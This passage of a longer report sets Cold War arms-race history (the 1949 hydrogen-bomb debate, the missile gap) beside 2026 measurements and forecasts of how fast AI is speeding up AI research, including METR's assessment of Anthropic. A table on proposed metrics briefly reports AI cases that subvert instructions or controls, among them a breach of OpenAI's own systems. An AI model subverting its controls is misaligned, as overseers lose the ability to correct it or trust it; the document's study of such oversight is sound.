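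The shock revived an older idea, a bomb that would release energy by fusing hydrogen atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. An ordinary atomic bomb would ignite the fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. Because deuterium is cheap and a designer could keep adding more, the explosion had no upper limit, but nobody knew whether the fuel would burn.

The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of success within five years. It also warned that theory could not show whether a design would work, so the government could find out only by building and testing the weapon's essential parts. It might take many tests to find a design that worked or to establish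 that none would.

None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort. Six wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon, which they feared might become an instrument of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

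The majority also rejected the argument for racing. They thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have the weapon within a decade, and doubted that American work would deter them from trying. If the Soviets did succeed, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with the new weapon. On this view, the United States would gain little by getting the weapon first, so it didn't much matter how close the Soviets were.

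The five commissioners took a different view of the Soviets. In their memorandum to President Truman, which Lilienthal (1949) transmitted as *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, they repeated that success was more likely than not and would take a minimum of about three years. But they added that the Soviets could probably succeed in a similar time, and that the United States would have to act vigorously at once to be reasonably sure of keeping level. They also warned that the two programmes together would intensify the arms race "in a new way".

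Even so, the commissioners split three to two against going ahead. Lilienthal, the chairman, argued that the bomb would add nothing to American strength. Henry Smyth pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to build at full speed. Gordon Dean replied that an announced renunciation would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about international controls and, if that failed, to go ahead. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were sure the Soviets would not hesitate to pursue the weapon and wanted to beat them to it.

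On January 31, 1950, Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, from the *Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files*, he ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to determine whether the hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, which sounded more modest than an order to build it. But the National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes officials who had recommended a policy review and asked whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions. Only a test could settle feasibility, so it was hard to investigate the weapon without developing it.

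Neither government held back or raised the matter with the other, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. So nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted a pledge.

### A breakthrough that nobody saw coming

From March 1950, most of the staff at Los Alamos worked a six-day week, according to a programme history in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents. But in August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that no one could yet say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or worth its cost. The researchers did not know whether a flame would travel along a cylinder of pure deuterium, or how much tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily, they would need to start it.

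That design never worked. In early 1951, Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a different one, in which energy from the atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel before it ignites. A test that spring showed that an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction, and in November 1952 the United States exploded its first full-scale device.

The advisers' estimate of five years proved reasonable, although the success came from a design that none of them had in 1949. One success can't show whether they were right to put the chance at "better than even". The case shows how little warning a laboratory may have before a breakthrough. In August 1950, Los Alamos was within a year of the decisive idea, and its scientists could not tell whether the problem was solvable. This resembles the memoryless search in the patent-race models.

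The thermonuclear weapons programme continued despite discouraging news in 1950, and encouraging news led to calls to expand it. Foster, as acting Secretary of Defense, wrote in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that new advances were significant enough to justify a fresh review of the whole effort, and the title shows that he wanted to intensify it. A single memorandum can't establish how the government as a whole reacted, but it fits the models in which firms speed up once the finish is within reach.

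The Soviet Union tested a weapon of similar design in November 1955, six years after the American debate. It might have done so whatever Truman decided, as the Joint Chiefs believed. Lilienthal's side could answer that nobody had tried to find out whether the Soviets would hold back if the United States did.

### The missile gap

In the next race, the feared threshold was a number of missiles rather than a single discovery. By 1960, both countries were building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear weapon from one to the other in about half an hour. American officials worried about when the Soviets would have enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a recollection from inside American intelligence, describes press reports that credited the Soviets with hundreds of missiles ready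 to fire when the United States had none. John Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

Official analysts were less certain. The 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, later published by the State Department, set out several programmes that the Soviets might be following. Under the fastest, a first salvo would be almost sure to cripple the bomber bases by about mid-1961, and under a slower one, the Soviets would reach that point late that year.

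Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, supplied better evidence of the difficulties in the Soviet missile programme. According to Weapons and Warfare, this did not immediately change the estimates, because it clashed with what analysts expected and they were not yet sure they could trust him. Photographs were harder to dismiss. U-2 spy planes had been improving the estimates since 1956, but Gresham credits the CORONA spy satellites and other new sources with making them credible.

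Until September 1961, US officials had worked with a figure of 50 to 100 operational Soviet missiles. That month, the intelligence agencies issued a new estimate, and the head of Air Force intelligence dissented from it. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the new estimate.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | September 1961 estimate | Air Force dissent |
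|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 10 to 25 | about 50 |
| Mid-1962 | little change expected before late 1962 | about 100 |
| Mid-1963 | 75 to 125 | about 250 |

The analysts believed the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome missiles and wait for a smaller model. The existing Soviet force was a grave threat to some American cities but only a limited threat to the American bombers and missiles that would strike back. The dangerous moment forecast for mid-1961 had not arrived.

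The photographs still left room for argument. They covered just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be well, and the Air Force could interpret the same evidence as showing two to five times as many launchers. They also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, about as many as estimated earlier, with most of them within reach of Europe.

Soviet propaganda had encouraged the overestimate by portraying the country's ICBM force as very strong. Firms in the race models sometimes hide a success to make a rival give up. The Soviets instead exaggerated a success, perhaps to gain influence abroad, and this gave their stronger rival a reason to build faster.

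### Whether the Americans slowed down

In models of disclosure, a leader who learns that its rival is far behind can be more careful. But the United States kept building, going from a few dozen ICBMs in 1961 to 1,054 by 1967. It might have built even more if the gap had seemed real, so the totals alone don't show how much the September estimate changed American plans.

The estimate itself gave reasons to keep building. Soviet leaders, according to the estimate, still wanted several hundred ICBM launchers and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. The good news was about current Soviet forces, but missile programmes take years, so planners build against the force they expect to face. An AI developer could be in the same position, because proof that a rival is behind today would not show where that rival will be when the next training run ends.

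In the estimate, analysts also expected Soviet plans to depend increasingly on American ones, including the growing number of protected American missile sites. By October 1972, the Soviets had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to an intelligence document on The Black Vault. American building may have contributed to this total, but analysts had already inferred that the Soviets wanted several hundred launchers, and that may have contributed too.

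### Errors in both directions

American officials overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, underestimated the Soviet Union's, and then overestimated Soviet missiles. Officials who had learned from the first mistake to discount frightening reports would have been even less prepared for the Soviet bomb. In two of these races, the larger unknown was the rival's progress, and photographs and captured letters could reduce that uncertainty. The hydrogen bomb race was the only one in which the main unknown was whether the weapon could be built at all. Los Alamos could not have learned whether its own design would work by spying on the Soviets in 1950, unless the Soviets had solved the problem first.

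None of these weapons helped to design its successor, although Los Alamos hoped that high-speed computers then under construction would speed up its calculations. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and the lead did not grow by itself during that time. Recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a larger one, which would make misjudging a rival more harmful and leave less time to correct the mistake.

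## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

American officials could eventually check their guesses about Soviet missiles against photographs. The closest equivalent in the AI race is data from inside the companies, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see some of it. Most of these measurements are estimates of an acceleration factor, the present speed of AI progress divided by its speed before AI contributed much to the research. A factor of 2 means that one year now brings as much progress as two years used to. The distance to the self-improvement threshold depends on how the next gain in capability will change that speed, which is harder to measure.

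### Tests that models outgrow

The oldest measurement tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. SWE-bench gives a model a real program with a reported bug and checks whether the model's fix passes the program's tests. Anthropic reports that scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100 percent in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to rerun a published study and reproduce its results, the success rate rose from about 20 percent to nearly 100 percent in fifteen months. A benchmark saturated in this way can't measure further progress.

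Anthropic also asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, a test with no maximum score. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring in advance, and engineers have presumably worked far more on a company's real training code, which leaves less room for improvement.

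Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how each session turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the result shows improvement between models but not that Claude has better judgment than researchers.

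METR gets around saturation by measuring the length of tasks. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure.

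Anthropic says the trend is accelerating, with the horizon's doubling time falling from seven months to four. But its three examples, taken alone, show a slowdown, with the horizon doubling about every 2.7 months in the first year and every 4 months in the second. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but they show how much the measured trend can depend on which models someone picks.

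The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could really be 7 hours or 37. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR's fastest workers tended to get the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also objects that some of the tasks have public solutions that models may have seen in training. Of the 35 task groups it traced, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks.

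In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Better models have to be tested on longer and more expensive tasks.

### Eight times as much code

A company can also count how much of its work AI does. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

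Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the eightfold increase would mean if a line of code were still worth as much as before. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula then gives

research output = √(code × other work)

so eight times as much code and the same amount of other work multiplies output by √8, or 2.8. The answer barely changed when Kwa varied how easily code can make up for a shortage of other work. It is more sensitive to the share of time that coding took. If that was a quarter, output rises only 1.7 times.

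The assumption about the value of a line of code is the weakest part of the argument, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa notes that in a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. Easier coding also encourages people to build things they would not have bothered to write by hand.

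The company's progress also speeds up by less than output per researcher does, because research needs computing power too. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the pace of progress is proportional to researcher output raised to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. The table applies both formulas to different guesses about how much of the new code is useful.

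| Increase in useful code | Researcher output | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

So the eightfold figure is compatible with a company moving nearly twice as fast as before and with one that has barely sped up.

### Asking researchers and timing them

In a March 2026 poll, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was a fourfold gain in productivity, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* urged the company to state its own view precisely and suggested that a third party run such surveys.

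METR had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

Even careful survey respondents may report how much AI speeds up a task when the question that matters is how much it increases the value of their work. Someone who builds an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day has saved a day only if the chart was worth a day's work. METR (2026) therefore surveyed AI users separately about speed and about the value of what they produced, but it still warns that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

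The best evidence that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up comes from a controlled trial. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI slowed the developers down by 20 percent. According to Kwa, the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20 percent.

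That trial used tools that are now very old. METR began another in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but many people refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It could not reliably time developers who had several AI agents working at once, and it found that participants held back some of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. If AI made a third of tasks four times faster and did not speed up the rest, and developers withheld exactly the tasks it sped up, the trial would find no effect. METR therefore considers its estimate of the speedup probably a lower bound and is redesigning the experiment.

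Trials of this kind get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, and the people who rely on it most are the first to drop out. Even a perfect trial would measure only how quickly one person finishes a task. At an AI company, that person may then wait weeks for a training run, so research as a whole may speed up less than individual tasks do.

### Pretraining loss

Measuring the models themselves avoids these problems with human subjects. Before a language model learns to answer questions, it learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers then test it on text that was not in its training data. The more probability it gives to the words that come next, the lower its pretraining loss.

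In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the yearly rise in the typical probability a model assigned to the correct continuation went from 2 percent to 17 percent.

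Loss has stayed informative while many benchmarks have become useless, but it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI developed reasoning models in that time, but loss alone would have suggested it was making almost no progress.

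The sudden drop in 2026 may be equally misleading. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, it applied two years of accumulated human research at once and had ample unused computing power for larger runs. On this account, the steep line would reflect a one-time gain from catching up. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The test set is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, which can alter the score.

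Broader capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from longer answers. A model with much better pretraining might make poorer use of extra thinking time, so its total capability would rise less than its loss suggests.

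Anthropic published its loss curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it misses reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a company could cross the self-improvement threshold without any change in its loss.

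### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

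METR's central estimate was that progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

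One measurement that can be checked uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these choices fit the data about equally well.

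The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised it to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). With only the public models, a single jump when Mythos appeared could explain the whole rise. The unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more likely, although dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well.

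The table sets this result beside the other figures from Anthropic.

| Measurement | Period | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls on their own work | October 2026 | 12 |
| Code merged per engineer | April to June 2026 | 8 |
| Research staff's estimate of their output | March 2026 | 4 |
| Kwa's estimate of researcher output | April to June 2026 | 2.8 |
| Growth of the capabilities index | Since October 2025 | 1.9 |

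The speedup factors don't necessarily contradict one another, because they measure different things. A researcher may set up an experiment twelve times faster but wait just as long for it to run, and then find nothing. Measurements that more directly track the progress of the models give smaller factors.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Research can speed up for reasons other than AI, and METR had to separate the causes largely by judgment. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. METR described this estimate as substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the causes. One researcher told METR that people now try many more ideas because AI can implement in hours what used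 to take a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same share, METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 give 1.2 and 2.1. The true acceleration factor would be a little higher in each case, because AI was already helping somewhat during the earlier period.

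The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than coding agents, may explain why Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025. OpenAI's models had a similar acceleration in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and their rate of improvement roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same kind of training later. Epoch AI, which designed the original index, also dates an industry-wide acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures shows no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

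This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 better than its view of October 2026. A switch to a better training method would raise the pace once, but help from AI should keep raising it as the models improve. With another year of scores, researchers could distinguish the two.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The speed surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt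 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Measurements still to be made

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed metrics to fill the gaps that benchmarks leave. Some track how much research AI does and how fast AI improves. Others track oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. For example, if AI produced code faster than people could review it, progress might look healthy while undetected errors accumulated. The table compares the main proposed metrics with the data that companies and outside researchers had collected by the end of 2026.

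| Proposed metric | What it could show | Collected so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Widely, but models have saturated many of them |
| Randomised comparisons of humans and AI | Real gains in productivity | METR's trials of outside developers |
| Staff surveys | Gains that staff notice, in safety and capability teams | Anthropic's and METR's surveys |
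| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | Anthropic showed METR its headcount |
| Split of computing power between uses | What the company gives priority to | METR saw training compute at Anthropic; Anthropic dropped a planned check of the split between capabilities and safety |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips | Whether machines are taking over from labour | On the list of neglected metrics |
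| How researchers spend their time | Which work remains with humans | On the list of neglected metrics |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions, and what AI may do without permission | How much control people have handed over | On the list of neglected metrics |
| Cases in which AI subverts its instructions or controls | Whether oversight is failing | OpenAI publishes some, including a July breach of its own systems |

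Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric is reliable and that combinations of metrics matter most. If AI took on more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work, for example, that would be more alarming than either change alone. They want companies to compare the metrics for safety teams with those for capability teams, since AI may speed up one kind of research more than the other. In Gan's models, whether slowing down makes anyone safer depends largely on that difference. Because some of the data is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

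Several of these metrics would also help locate the threshold. Records of researchers' time would show which tasks AI has not taken over, and spending on chips and wages would help show whether a shortage of computing power is slowing research. Burtsev's reproduction number would still lack one input, the effect of better AI on later research.

### Two laboratories with the same speed

Suppose AI has cut the time two laboratories each take to double the quality of their software from eight months to four. An evaluator would measure an acceleration factor of 2 at both. AI then takes over all the research, on a fixed stock of chips, with no immediate change in speed. The laboratories differ only in r, the returns to research effort, which is 0.8 at one and 1.5 at the other. The formula given earlier gives these doubling times.

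| Doubling | Months, r = 0.8 | Factor, r = 0.8 | Months, r = 1.5 | Factor, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Third | 5.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Fourth | 6.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Fifth | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

The two laboratories look the same in the first measurement, but by the fifth doubling the first laboratory is back at its old pace, while the second is moving five times as fast and still accelerating.

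A third laboratory might also measure a speedup of 2 because AI does half of its researchers' work instantly and none of the other half. Its speedup would stay at 2 until AI could do more of the work, whatever its r. Its present speed would not show whether it was a month or a decade from full automation.

Repeated measurements would distinguish the first two laboratories only slowly. If each measurement were as imprecise as METR's index estimate, the ranges for the second doubling would still overlap, at about 1.3 to 2.5 for the first laboratory and 2.0 to 3.7 for the second. They would stop overlapping only in the third doubling, which the second laboratory begins about seven months after the takeover and the first about nine months after. By then, the second laboratory would be moving at more than three times its old pace.

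## Surveys and forecasts of when the threshold will be reached

No measurement yet shows how close a laboratory is to the self-improvement threshold, so its leaders have to act on their beliefs about it. Researchers have collected such beliefs in interviews and surveys, and several forecasters have published estimates with their reasoning.

### What 25 researchers believed

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They had invited 182 people, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They found seven of the participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and contacts, some of them from a training programme in AI safety. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine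 were academics.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. A shortage of computing power came up in 11 of them. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

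Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought automated research would take conceptual breakthroughs. Everyone at a frontier company described regular conversations at work about recursive self-improvement. In universities, raising the subject could damage a researcher's reputation, and one PhD student said people who did so risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot."

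Company staff may know better, because they have watched AI overcome supposed limits up close. But believers also choose to join these companies, and a company that needs investors has a reason to exaggerate. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Whoever is right, the company researchers' beliefs matter more to the race than the sample's average, because their employers determine how fast it goes.

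Those employers may be wrong about what their rivals believe. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there doubted an intelligence explosion was possible any time soon, and that Chinese AI companies mostly wanted to make money from applications. This is one person's impression from 2025, but it suggests that Chinese companies may not be racing towards the self-improvement threshold.

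The sample was small and not random. The first author alone sorted the answers into themes, and the AI model Claude classified some of them for the charts. Field and colleagues also defined research automation loosely, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, which AI was already doing by late 2026. Eth's stricter definition requires AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Two people could therefore both call automation urgent while worrying about events years apart.

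### Probabilities of a sudden acceleration

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey that used a much more exact definition. Respondents estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute (which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms) would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting, and 8 percent among ten "superforecasters" with excellent records in general forecasting contests.

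When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, their medians became 20.5 and 18 percent, so seeing AI do this would settle most of their disagreement about acceleration. They still disagreed about what acceleration leads to. The experts put the chance of each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, above 18 percent, while the superforecasters put each below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close this gap, so someone can agree that the threshold is near and still see little danger in crossing it. METR treats the numbers as only suggestive because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

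The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the pilot with METR, also has a larger panel whose members include leading AI scientists, economists, policy experts and technical staff from frontier companies (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters updated their 2025 estimates of how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8. Only 15 percent raised their estimate by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. They answered before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, and their estimates for 2040 may not reflect changes in their views about 2027.

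### Forecasts after METR's assessment

The assessment found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which led some forecasters to change their predicted dates within days. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, asked how much faster the researchers themselves must be working.

Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms, and growth in compute had not sped up. To double the overall rate of growth, algorithms must now improve three times as fast if they supplied half of the earlier growth, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then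 be four to nine times as productive. The faster pace also uses up easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate of labour productivity today to ten times its earlier level.

That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally, but such self-reports are unreliable, and Kwa's estimate for the spring was only 2.8. If the gains keep compounding, Cotra's extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this reading naive. It assumes that better AI will outweigh diminishing returns, and the estimates of r don't settle whether it will.

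The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also moved its forecasts earlier. Its milestone is the point at which a company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, gave even odds of reaching it before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The acceleration they now inferred had been less than 4 percent likely even under Kokotajlo's version of their model.

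The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the median date for fully automated coding had moved three to five years later since the original scenario, mainly because the group had improved its model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because progress had been faster than expected. A company that set its pace by these forecasts would have had to change its plans three times in a year.

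Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, changed his forecast more. In mid-2025, according to notes from the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

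Patel's main argument comes from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Ord had objected that AI still shows little sign of asking profound new questions. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas AI companies mainly want to know which training method works, so trying many combinations of known ideas would help them more. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because checking a training method can take a large experiment, while checking a proof takes few resources.

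Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, finds the evidence for such a feedback loop too thin. He doubts whether AI could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and data without stalling. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 as around 20 percent, though Erdil himself said 10 to 20 percent. His median date for full automation is 2040. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50 percent. Both agreed that even the lower figure calls for a serious plan.

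Forecasts may differ partly because forecasters have access to different information. In September, Patel spoke to three researchers from more open companies, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the conversation, all three found it credible that researchers would become ten times as productive within two years. Two months later, Cotra concluded that researchers at Anthropic had probably already reached that level.

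| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR's experts, 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | 20 percent |
| METR's superforecasters, 2025 | The same | 8 percent |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35 to 65 percent |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Above 50 percent |
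| Erdil | The same | 10 to 20 percent |
| Schulman | AI surpasses top experts at all mental work done on a computer | 3 to 4 years from September 2026 |
| Patel | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

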